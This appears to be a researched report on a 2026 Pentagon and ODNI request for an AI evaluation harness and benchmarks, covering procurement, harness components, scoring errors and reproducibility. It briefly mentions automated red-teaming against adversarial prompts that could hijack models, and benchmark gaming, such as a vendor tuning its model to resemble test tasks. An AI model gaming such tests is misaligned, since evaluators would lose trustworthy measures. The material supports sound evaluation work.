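# MYSTIC DEPOT: the Department of War and ODNI's request for an AI evaluation harness and benchmarks

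## The March 2026 request and why it was made

MYSTIC DEPOT is a US government effort to obtain a common system for testing artificial intelligence (AI). On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use, asked companies to propose one by 24 March. DIU acted for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The government wants software that runs tests on AI products, known as an evaluation harness, and a method for writing tests, known as benchmarks, that are based on the government's own work.

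According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, officials wrote that the two parts should together allow "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system against government-defined criteria". A reproducible test should give much the same result when run again under the same settings. A vendor-agnostic harness can test any company's system without favouring one supplier or design. With "government-defined criteria", the buyer, not the seller, decides what good performance is. The officials added that the government "intends to use this harness across multiple programs", so they did not want one built for a single programme.

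### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many of the products that the Pentagon now buys use large language models. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025 to cover government purchases of these models, defines them as generative AI models whose training on "vast, diverse datasets" lets them produce responses in natural language (reproduced by the law firm McCarter & English, 2026). The March request uses the broader phrase "any AI system", which would include, for instance, software that recognises vehicles in photographs. But much of the detail in the request, such as its mention of adversarial prompts, points to language models and the products that companies build on them.

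An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or searching files, to reach a goal. For example, an agent asked for a summary may open forty files, run several searches and save a finished document, whereas a model on its own would just return text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring. The harness is the software that connects to an AI system, gives it the tasks, records what it does, scores it and reports the result. In an invented example from a supply-planning benchmark, the task is to calculate how much diesel a convoy of twelve trucks needs to travel 250 kilometres if each truck burns 40 litres per 100 kilometres. The harness sends this text to the model and stores the reply. It then applies a scoring rule, which extracts the final number from the reply and awards one point only if it matches the answer key, 1,200 litres.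 A model that gets 164 of 200 such items right scores 82 per cent.

Judging a score of 82 per cent requires a baseline, which is a reference score from people or a known model. If supply officers average 95 per cent on the same items, the model is a poor substitute for them. A version of the item for agents might move the fuel consumption figure out of the question and into a folder of vehicle manuals. The harness would then record which files the agent opened as well as its answer.

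### The agencies behind the request

DIU is headquartered in Silicon Valley and exists to bring commercial products into the armed forces. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, links the unit to defence leaders' concern that the department was not adopting commercial technology at the speed and scale it needed. Doug Beck, testifying to a House subcommittee as DIU's director, said the unit's role was to make sure commercial technology helps meet the department's challenges, alongside equipment designed specially for defence.

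One of three memoranda dated 9 January 2026, two months before the request, made DIU responsible for "commercial product innovation" across the department, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Since officials chose DIU, they were probably looking for a product that companies already sell or could adapt fairly quickly, rather than a long research project.

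The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) published the request as an "Area of Interest", a notice that describes a problem and invites short proposals under its competitive procedure, the commercial solutions opening. DIU says in its general terms for companies that it writes these notices far more broadly than standard government solicitations, to leave room for creative answers and attract firms with no experience of government bidding. The requirements are therefore closer to a wish list than to an engineering specification.

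It makes practical sense for ODNI to be part of the request. Several of the intelligence agencies it coordinates, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, are inside the Department of War, and an intelligence analyst may well use the same commercial model as an army staff officer, only on a more secret network. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also shown an interest in AI testing before March. Its separate *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) had a closing date of 19 February. A request for information gathers ideas from companies without promising a purchase.

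### What the government asked for

The requirements in the table come from three news accounts. DefenseScoop and Michael Peck, a defence journalist writing in *Military Times*, quote the notice at some length. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* mostly paraphrases it, so the lines that rest on ExecutiveGov alone follow the government's wording less closely.

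| Part | What the government wants | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Operation on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped systems (physically separate from outside networks) | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | A model interface, to connect to the system under test | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | An execution engine, to run the tasks | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | A measurement and scoring system | DefenseScoop |
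| Harness | An output and reporting layer | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | Continuous monitoring, with automatic intake and evaluation of models | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | Evaluation of agents | Peck; ExecutiveGov |
| Harness | Simulation of operational stress and failing networks | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | Automated red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the system under test) | DefenseScoop |
| Harness | Expert review of people alone, AI alone and the two together | DefenseScoop |
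| Harness | No built-in advantage for any design or vendor | Peck |
| Benchmarks | Coverage of unclassified, secret and top secret work | DefenseScoop |
| Benchmarks | A way to establish which abilities matter for a mission | Peck |
| Benchmarks | A way to break those abilities into measurable tasks | Peck |
| Benchmarks | Realistic scenarios | ExecutiveGov |
| Benchmarks | Clear scoring criteria | ExecutiveGov |
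| Benchmarks | Baselines from open models | ExecutiveGov |
| Benchmarks | Validity, reliability and the power to tell levels of performance apart | ExecutiveGov |
| Benchmarks | Maintenance as requirements and models change | ExecutiveGov |
| Benchmarks | Resistance to gaming | DefenseScoop |
| Benchmarks | Results that decision makers can understand and act on | Peck |
| Benchmarks | Training materials | ExecutiveGov |

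In the benchmark half of the list, the government requests a procedure more than a finished set of questions. It also wants to know how to choose which abilities to test and how to keep the tests current, so a company that supplied only good test questions would leave out most of the request. The training materials suggest that officials want their own staff to be able to write new benchmarks after the company leaves, although the reported wording does not say this explicitly.

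The DIU wording that Peck quotes on red-teaming covers adversarial prompts and attack patterns of any origin, so it would include prompts written by an employee or a criminal as well as those generated by an enemy's AI. Peck explains the requirement more narrowly, as a check on whether enemy AI can hijack or confuse friendly models.

### Keeping pace with new models

DIU gave its main reason in a passage of the notice that Peck quotes. It wrote that the government needs a testing system able to "keep pace by continuously assessing new models" against benchmarks for particular missions. A test result describes only the version of the model that was tested. AI companies replace their models every few months, and sometimes faster, so a six-month test campaign may end after the tested model has already been replaced. DIU also wanted to learn "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes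 than either humans or AI alone", which testing a model by itself cannot show.

The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, also pressed for speed in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum issued to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he complained of the prospect of working with models that are months or years old. He directed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that would allow "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", so a company that cannot deliver updates on that schedule is at a disadvantage when competing for contracts.

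The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing, because installing the model and getting any necessary security approval must happen in the same month. A team that writes test questions and grades answers by hand would struggle to meet that deadline for one model, let alone for models from several vendors at once. A harness that automatically takes in a new model and runs stored benchmarks could plausibly finish the evaluation in days. MYSTIC DEPOT therefore fits the rule well, but the connection between them is an inference. The memorandum mentions neither MYSTIC DEPOT nor DIU, and DefenseScoop describes the push by Hegseth and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as background to the request, without reporting that either man ordered it.

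The memorandum also contains language that could be used against testing. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including "test and evaluation and certification", and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He was probably objecting to slow testing rather than to testing itself, since his complaint concerns policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and a quick automated test removes the delay while keeping the check. Still, a commander in a hurry could cite the same passage to field a model before the harness had produced a result. None of the requirements in the three news accounts makes a passing score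 a condition of use.

The number of models in daily use has grown since. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first product. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, the model first developed by xAI, on 31 August 2026. A dispute over terms of use had kept out Anthropic's Claude. All three products on the portal are cleared at Impact Level 5, which concerns how the computing environment protects sensitive unclassified data. A logistics officer can't tell from that clearance which of the three makes fewer mistakes in a fuel plan. A common harness could answer that question if someone had written a benchmark for fuel plans.

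Others outside the department had identified the same gap. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking as the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a benchmarking hub led jointly by CDAO and DIU, on the grounds that the department "lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks". MYSTIC DEPOT fits the description "standardized" much better than "enforceable". The House and Senate armed services committees also both wrote teams for overseeing and assessing AI models into their versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial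 Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

### The separate order for objectivity benchmarks

The January memorandum contains a second instruction about testing, which is easy to confuse with MYSTIC DEPOT because it also uses the word "benchmarks". In a paragraph on what "responsible AI" should mean, Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in the department. He barred models that "incorporate ideological “tuning” that interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". Tuning is further training that adjusts how a model answers, and every commercial language model undergoes some. Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to produce "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". In the same paragraph, he gave the department's buyers 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services,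 which concerns what the military may do with a model rather than how well it performs.

Hegseth did not define objectivity any further. His wording suggests that an objective model is one that answers truthfully and whose makers have not trained it to shade its answers for ideological reasons. Executive Order 14319 states a similar idea more fully, though the memorandum does not cite it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order calls for models that prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order also forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The memorandum instead cites Executive Order 14179, on American dominance in AI, so we can only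 guess whether it shares Executive Order 14319's definition of objectivity.

Turning such a definition into a benchmark is hard. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted that military AI needs factually accurate outputs but argued that Hegseth had mixed this need with "political positioning". In remarks carried by the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Dalton asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends priorities for targeting, and called the 90-day deadline "unrealistic". His objection about objectivity is a strong one for the work ODNI's agencies specialise in. A test writer can score a question about the year of a treaty against an answer key, but no key exists yet for what a foreign government will do next spring, and two honest analysts may disagree about it. A benchmark could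 still test narrower properties than objectivity, such as whether a model treats matching questions about two political parties alike or expresses uncertainty when the evidence conflicts.

Most of the evidence suggests that MYSTIC DEPOT and this order were separate efforts. Hegseth gave the objectivity task to CDAO, while DIU and ODNI launched MYSTIC DEPOT, and the requirements reported in the press concern mission performance and do not mention ideology. The objectivity deadline, 90 days from 9 January, fell on 9 April 2026, only 16 days after companies' answers to DIU were due. DIU says on its *Work With Us* page that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days. Even 60 days from the request would have been 10 May, so a company with a MYSTIC DEPOT agreement would normally have started work after the objectivity deadline. A harness that tests any system against "government-defined criteria"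 could certainly run an objectivity benchmark if the government supplied one, and an award notice or a CDAO instruction that assigned it such tests would change this assessment.

On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance on truthfulness and neutrality in AI purchases. Harper describes a memorandum from John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, with templates that buyers can adapt: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, standard wording listing the documents bidders must submit, and contract clauses. The guidance makes compliance with the White House's principles mandatory, but in Harper's account the evidence of compliance is what contractors disclose about their models rather than test scores.

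## How the Defense Innovation Unit buys a prototype

For MYSTIC DEPOT, DIU chose the commercial solutions opening (CSO), a procedure it has used since 2016. Companies compete by submitting a few pages of text instead of a long formal bid. The winners sign an other transaction agreement, which GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes as generally exempt from federal procurement regulations and the oversight that goes with them. DIU's director, Owen West, told a House subcommittee in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026) that the Pentagon's November 2025 strategy makes this route the default for buying software.

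10 U.S.C. § 4022 lets the Pentagon use other transaction agreements for prototypes. A prototype can be a proof of concept, a pilot, a new defence use of a commercial product or even a business process. A software harness fits this definition easily, and a method for writing benchmarks probably does too, although it is a procedure rather than a product.

### From a five-page brief to a signed agreement

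The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company first submits a solution brief, which DIU recommends keeping to no more than five pages or fifteen slides. The brief describes the technology, says whether it already exists or still needs development, and gives the company's sales or the money it has raised. Officials judge whether the idea is relevant to the published problem, is technically sound and feasible, and offers the government something new or little used. They do not compare briefs with one another. Every submission must be unclassified, so a bidder for MYSTIC DEPOT had to explain how it would build top secret benchmarks without describing a real top secret task.

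DIU then invites some companies to pitch, in person or online. It can limit the number, so a company with a good brief may not be invited. At the pitch the company must give a rough price, a schedule and its "data rights assertions", meaning the intellectual property it claims and how this would limit the government's use of the product. Officials weigh all three, along with the technical questions from the first step and the health of the business. They may then ask for a full proposal, turn the company down, or tell it that they like the idea but lack the resources. In the last case, the company stays eligible for 180 days after its pitch.

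The full proposal contains a statement of work, a detailed schedule and a total price. DIU's experts assess it while the two sides negotiate, and the company may propose its own licence terms. Officials also check some legal conditions, such as whether a "nontraditional" contractor contributes significantly to the project. If none does, the companies must normally pay a third of the cost. A nontraditional contractor is one that has had no Pentagon contract subject to full federal cost accounting standards for at least a year, so even a very large AI company could qualify. DIU may still cancel its request for a proposal at any point before an agreement is signed.

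Companies pay for their own briefs, and for their pitches and proposals unless DIU agrees otherwise. The government starts paying under the prototype agreement. GAO found that DIU's partners provided more than 90 per cent of the funds committed to prototypes from fiscal year 2016 to 2023. DefenseScoop's account of the MYSTIC DEPOT request doesn't include a budget or identify the office that would pay.

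The work should generally last no more than 24 months. During that time, DIU and the company can agree to adapt the prototype for other federal organisations. This would be useful for a harness meant for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, because an agency could join late without a new competition.

### Production without a second competition

If the prototype succeeds, the government can negotiate a production contract with the same company without inviting other bids. According to GAO, the prototype award must itself have been competitive, and the CSO procedure exists largely to meet that condition. The programme manager and the agreements officer decide in writing whether the project has succeeded. They can count it as a success if it met its main technical goals, satisfied the measures written into the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result. They can also move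 one part of a project into production while the rest continues, so DIU could buy a working harness at scale before the benchmark method is finished.

A production contract can be far larger than the prototype agreement. Defense Daily's *DIU Awards Vannevar Labs Contract To Transition Data Analysis Solution Into Production* describes a production award worth up to $99 million, including $16 million initially, for a tool that collects adversaries' public data. A company that wins a small prototype agreement for MYSTIC DEPOT may therefore be the only candidate for a system that many programmes later depend on.

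DIU can reduce this risk by funding several prototypes at once, as it often does. For Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to link government and commercial satellite networks, DIU received 132 proposals and had signed nine agreements by September 2023. Funding two or three competing harnesses would cost more at first, but the government would still have a choice at the production stage.

### A new version of the rules, two days after the request

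A revised CSO replaced the March 2020 version on 13 March 2026, while companies were still preparing their answers to the MYSTIC DEPOT request. It applies to all solution briefs "unless otherwise noted" in the notice they answer. The revised version therefore most likely governed this request, at least for briefs that arrived from 13 March onward, though an exception in the MYSTIC DEPOT notice would change that.

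DIU issued the revision as a complete replacement, without a list of changes. Some of the text must be new, because it refers to the Office of the Secretary of War and a 2022 amendment of the prototype law, neither of which existed in March 2020. The basic procedure seems to have stayed the same, since GAO described the same three phases and the same limits of five pages or fifteen slides in February 2025.

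### DIU's record

The figures for 2023 below come from the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, and those for 2024 from Beck's testimony.

| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New solicitations | 33 | 27 |
| Proposals received | 1,768 | 2,436 |
| Prototype awards | 90 | 81 |
| Value of prototype awards | $298 million | $403.8 million |
| Solutions moved to production | 10 | 13 |
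| Cumulative transition rate | 51% | 56% |

In 2024 DIU had about 90 proposals and three awards for each solicitation. The ratio is rough, because some awards came from the previous year's solicitations, but it suggests the odds a MYSTIC DEPOT bidder faced. Over its history, by Beck's count, DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 companies. More than 91 per cent of those companies were nontraditional contractors.

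By the end of fiscal year 2023, 62 of DIU's 450 prototype agreements, or 14 per cent, had led to production. DIU's transition rate of 51 per cent counts only projects in which at least one prototype is complete. There is a case for this, since many of the other prototypes were still under way. But DIU officials told GAO that even a prototype that works well can never reach production because the office that wants it can't secure long-term funding. The move to production can also take years. The Navy had two successful prototypes of a small underwater vehicle in 2019 and had moved one of them to production by 2023.

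Awards usually take longer than the 60 to 90 days that the Defense Innovation Unit advertises. GAO found that 85 per cent of the awards from fiscal years 2016 to 2023 missed the 90-day goal and that the average award took about 172 days. DIU officials kept the goal but called it an ideal that they could not achieve soon. Counting from 24 March 2026, the 90-day goal falls on 22 June and the 172-day average on 12 September.

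GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not tell how well it was doing. Of the five performance goals DIU used until 2023, only two had consistent targets, the time to make an award and the time to complete a prototype. DIU set a target for moving technology into production, arguably the most important goal, only in some years. In 2023 it adopted a new strategy aimed at the military's most critical needs, but in September 2024 it still had no measurable goals for that strategy.

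DIU accepted GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that it would include targets in its assessment for fiscal year 2026. In August 2026 GAO still listed all six recommendations as open. West told Congress in May 2026 that DIU would "measure everything", and in July he described plans for public scorecards in an interview for DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026). The scorecards would include a measure of how quickly DIU signs agreements.

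### Lessons from other AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Several of its findings apply directly to a testing system, including the need to try a product before committing to it. Officials on Maven, a programme that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery, gave fairly small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. They did this because Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements for the AI, so officials could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered.

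DIU can decide a CSO competition without such a trial, because the second step is only a pitch unless the notice asks for a demonstration. In that case, the trial has to take place during the prototype period. DIU could, for instance, run the same model on the same tasks in two competing harnesses and investigate any difference in the scores.

Data rights are harder to fix later. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share an AI system's damage assessments with other federal and state bodies because they had not obtained the necessary rights when they made the award. The same mistake in MYSTIC DEPOT could prevent an intelligence agency from passing a benchmark to the Army, or prevent the government from moving its tests to another company's harness. Some officials GAO interviewed advised agencies to prioritize owning data over owning algorithms. For this project,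 that would mean owning the tasks, answer keys and test records, even if the company kept ownership of the harness and licensed it to the government.

A government that owns its tests but can run them on only one product still depends on that product's supplier. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to include contract terms against this kind of lock-in and to encourage offers with portable data and clear prices. Costs can grow quickly with use. The Army rejected one proposal to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. If a harness supplier charged by the test or by the programme, the Pentagon could face a similar bill once every new model had to go through the harness.

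GAO also found that the Pentagon, like the other three agencies, did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases. The department agreed to start doing so, but until it does, the team buying MYSTIC DEPOT may have to rely on informal conversations to learn about Maven's mistakes.

### When the company that builds the test also sells models

If a company that sells a language model won the agreement, it could bias a benchmark without cheating. When writing one for supply planning, for example, it might try out draft questions on its own model, which it knows best, and drop those that seem confusing. The remaining questions would suit that model, and rival models might lose a few points over the format of their answers, making the ranking wrong. The company would also see where its competitors' models fail, which is valuable commercial information, and its engineers could train the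 next version of its own model on tasks resembling the test. A firm that tunes other companies' models for a fee has much the same problem, since it could end up grading its own work.

Ordinary federal procurement rules have long restricted contractors from evaluating their own products, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. Other transaction agreements are generally outside those rules, and the revised CSO has no equivalent clause for bidders. It does apply the Procurement Integrity Act, which mainly protects confidential bid information and restricts job talks between bidders and the officials handling a purchase. Outside advisers who help judge submissions must sign non-disclosure agreements, and support contractors in that role may not do technical research sponsored by DIU. These protections cover the choice of a winner but do not prevent the winner from later testing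 a model it sells.

DIU can use the agreement to close this gap, because the terms are negotiable. It could bar the harness supplier from competing for certain model contracts, give the harness and the benchmarks to different companies, or have an outside group check the scores. ExecutiveGov reported two requirements that help a little. The harness must not favour any vendor, and bidders must set fair baselines with open models. Because anyone can download an open model, a rival with access to the tasks could repeat the baseline test and catch a reference score that looked wrong.

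A complete ban on companies that sell models would exclude some of the best evaluation engineers, who work for model developers because those companies test their systems constantly. OMB's guidance offers a less drastic safeguard: agencies should run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data the system will handle in use. For MYSTIC DEPOT, the company would supply the software and the method, while government staff would write and keep the final test items. This would work only if the agencies had enough trained people to write the items, and officials at all the agencies GAO studied said that technical experts were hard to get.

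### No public award found by December 2026

Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no public award, cancellation or later notice for MYSTIC DEPOT. DIU may still have made an award, since it does not always publish the details of its agreements. In 2024, for example, it awarded what GAO could describe only as "an unspecified number" of agreements for uncrewed boats. The intelligence agencies' involvement is another reason to expect little publicity.

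By 5 December, 256 days had passed since the deadline for briefs, well beyond DIU's average time to an award. Under the 180-day rule, any company that had pitched by early June and was still waiting for DIU to find resources had lost its eligibility by then. Fewer companies are therefore probably still in contention, even if DIU has made no award.

DIU also reorganised in the meantime. When West spoke to DefenseScoop in July, DIU was merging seven technology portfolios, including one for AI, into three: drones and autonomous warfare, networks that link sensors to weapons, and technologies that promise very large improvements in price, speed or capability. AI was to become part of all three, and West said special AI projects would continue. The reorganisation may have delayed MYSTIC DEPOT or moved it to another team, but no public statement connects the two.

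## The evaluation harness: running a test and comparing systems

The harness DIU wants has five parts, according to DefenseScoop: a model interface, an execution engine, a measurement and scoring system, an output and reporting layer, and continuous monitoring. Free software already does most of this work, so a company bidding for MYSTIC DEPOT could build on it.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote one of the first general harnesses, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Before then, research teams often wrote their own code for the same benchmark, and small differences in that code could change a model's score. Course slides from the University of Toronto describe the harness as a single codebase "to evaluate any benchmark on any model". Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) followed in 2022. It tested 30 models on shared sets of questions and measured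 properties such as robustness and bias as well as accuracy. Both harnesses were mainly for tests in which a model answers once, without using tools.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is closer to what DIU described. AISI's *Inspect* lists components for prompts, tools, longer conversations and grading by a second model. The framework can run agents built by outside companies, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and AISI supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations with it. AISI has helped the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal AI testing centre, adopt Inspect's tools for isolating agents during a test.

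The Pentagon had also looked into a harness of its own before 2026. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reported on the idea to the office that oversees the department's operational testing.

### One test item, from question to report

In Inspect, a test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the agent version of the convoy question, the dataset holds the question, the folder of vehicle manuals and the answer key. The solver contains the model's instructions and tools, and the scorer grades the model's answer.

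The model interface takes the question, a list of available tools, and settings such as the maximum reply length, and translates them into the format a particular vendor's service expects. It gets back text or a request to use a tool, along with a count of tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure and price text. Inspect has built-in connections to more than 20 model providers. It also supports models that run on the tester's own machines, which testers would need on a network without internet access.

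Connecting the harness to models is mostly routine engineering, but it causes a lot of errors. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, ran the same open models through different hosting companies for *Why benchmarking is hard* and got different scores. Some hosts refused requests when busy, and others cut replies short. One host never received the setting that controls how long a model reasons, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Epoch AI also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newly released model than established ones. This is awkward for the Pentagon, because under its 30-day rule it would test models when they are newest.

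The execution engine passes the question to the model, then carries out each tool request and returns the result until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. It records every step in a transcript, from the first search of the folder to the final answer.

The computing environment is the usual source of trouble here. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Even an environment that works properly can affect the score. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores under the largest and smallest allocations differed by 6 percentage points. A moderate surplus of resources mainly prevented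 crashes, while a larger one let agents solve problems they could not solve otherwise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since calibrated the time, processor capacity and memory for its tasks.

The scoring system turns the final answer into a numerical score. For the convoy question, it must accept both "1200 L" and "1,200 litres". A rule that stops reading at the comma would read the second answer as 1 and mark it wrong. An essay or an intelligence summary has no single correct answer, so testers often ask a second language model to grade it. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies that includes CAISI's and AISI's countries, recommends checking the model's grades against human grades on a representative sample.

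The scoring code can be wrong. In late 2026 AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that could shift the answer letters in multiple-choice questions with blank options. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports 13 trials in which the grader crashed after an agent rebuilt part of a program, because agent and grader were using different copies of the same supporting software. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents tested. A buyer using the faulty version would probably still have chosen well if they only wanted the best agent, but might have rejected a good product if they required a minimum score of, say, 70 per cent.

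The reporting layer turns the scores and transcripts into a report that an official can read. How to score technical failures is an easily overlooked choice. Suppose 10 of 200 items end in a connection error and the model gets 156 of the other 190 right. Its score is 78 per cent if errors count as wrong answers and 82 per cent if the harness leaves them out. Epoch AI counted them as wrong when it compared hosts, which made sense because it wanted to know how well each host worked. When comparing models, it is usually fairer to leave errors out, as long as the report states how many there were.

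An average also hides the kind of mistake a model makes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that researchers there used a second model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a list of rules. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores did not show.

Continuous monitoring repeats the whole process when a vendor releases a new model. It should also retest old models from time to time, because a company can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Changes in the score are hard to interpret. If the score on convoy questions falls by five points, the cause could be the model, the host, the agent software or an update to the harness.

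A simple safeguard is to keep an unchanged open model on government machines and run it alongside each new model. If the unchanged model's score also falls, the problem is probably in the testing system. DIU already wants open models for baselines and could use the same ones for this check.

### What must stay the same

A second laboratory can repeat a test only if it knows how the first ran it. NAAIMES recommends recording the model version, the host, the exact revision of the test code and all the settings, and keeping the full logs. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question and keeps an internal link from each evaluation to the code that produced it.

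| What to fix and record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | A host may serve a compressed copy of the model or accept shorter inputs |
| Prompt | A change in wording can alter an agent's actions as well as its answer |
| Sampling settings | These control how much randomness there is in the choice of each word |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost |
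| Tools and agent software | The set of tools determines what an agent is able to try |
| Time and token limits | A low limit can stop an agent before it finishes |
| Number of attempts | A model with three tries per item has more chances to succeed |
| Benchmark and harness version | A corrected task or scoring rule changes the scores |

Even with all of these fixed, a second run will usually give a somewhat different score. Turning temperature, the best-known sampling setting, down to zero should make the model always pick the most likely next word, but NAAIMES points out that outputs still vary, partly because of how a host groups requests from different users. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and found that a score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they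 picked. A government that wants "reproducible" results should therefore ask for a range rather than an exact number.

Repeating a test also shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. An agent that scores 70 per cent may fail the same 30 tasks out of 100 on every run, or a different 30 each time. A commander could keep the first kind of agent away from the tasks it can't do, but the second kind might fail at any task. The Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times, want testers to measure this consistency separately.

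### How far the scaffold moves a score

In this report, "harness" means the system that runs the test, and "scaffold" means the prompts, tools and control software around a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, is a scaffold. Many papers use "harness" for what we call the scaffold.

Some of the reported effects are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a software benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one option in the testing software lowered GPT-4o's score from 67 to 40 per cent. However, the test had only 15 tasks, so the drop amounts to four tasks, and chance variation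 between single trials was about two tasks.

Chance is the main weakness of this evidence, because most comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. Switching the model changed 26 per cent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

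Two other recent studies found that the model matters more than the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the model for 2.7 per cent and the task for 32 per cent. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many agent benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold.

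These are averages, but a buyer chooses a particular product, and Liu and Han also found pairings of model and scaffold in which the scaffold clearly mattered. On the larger set, one of the Qwen models scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not continue a reply that reaches the length limit. 34 of the model's attempts ended that way, and 33 of those failed. On the hardest tasks, one of the DeepSeek models scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester who had tried only one of these two models would have misjudged how OpenCode affects the other.

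How well the scaffold is connected to the benchmark may matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. A vendor-agnostic harness needs a good connection to every product it tests, and this result suggests that a product might score much lower if the contractor neglected its connection.

The scaffold also affects cost, sometimes more than it affects accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code gave no detectable gain in accuracy. A report that gave only accuracy would make the two scaffolds look equally good.

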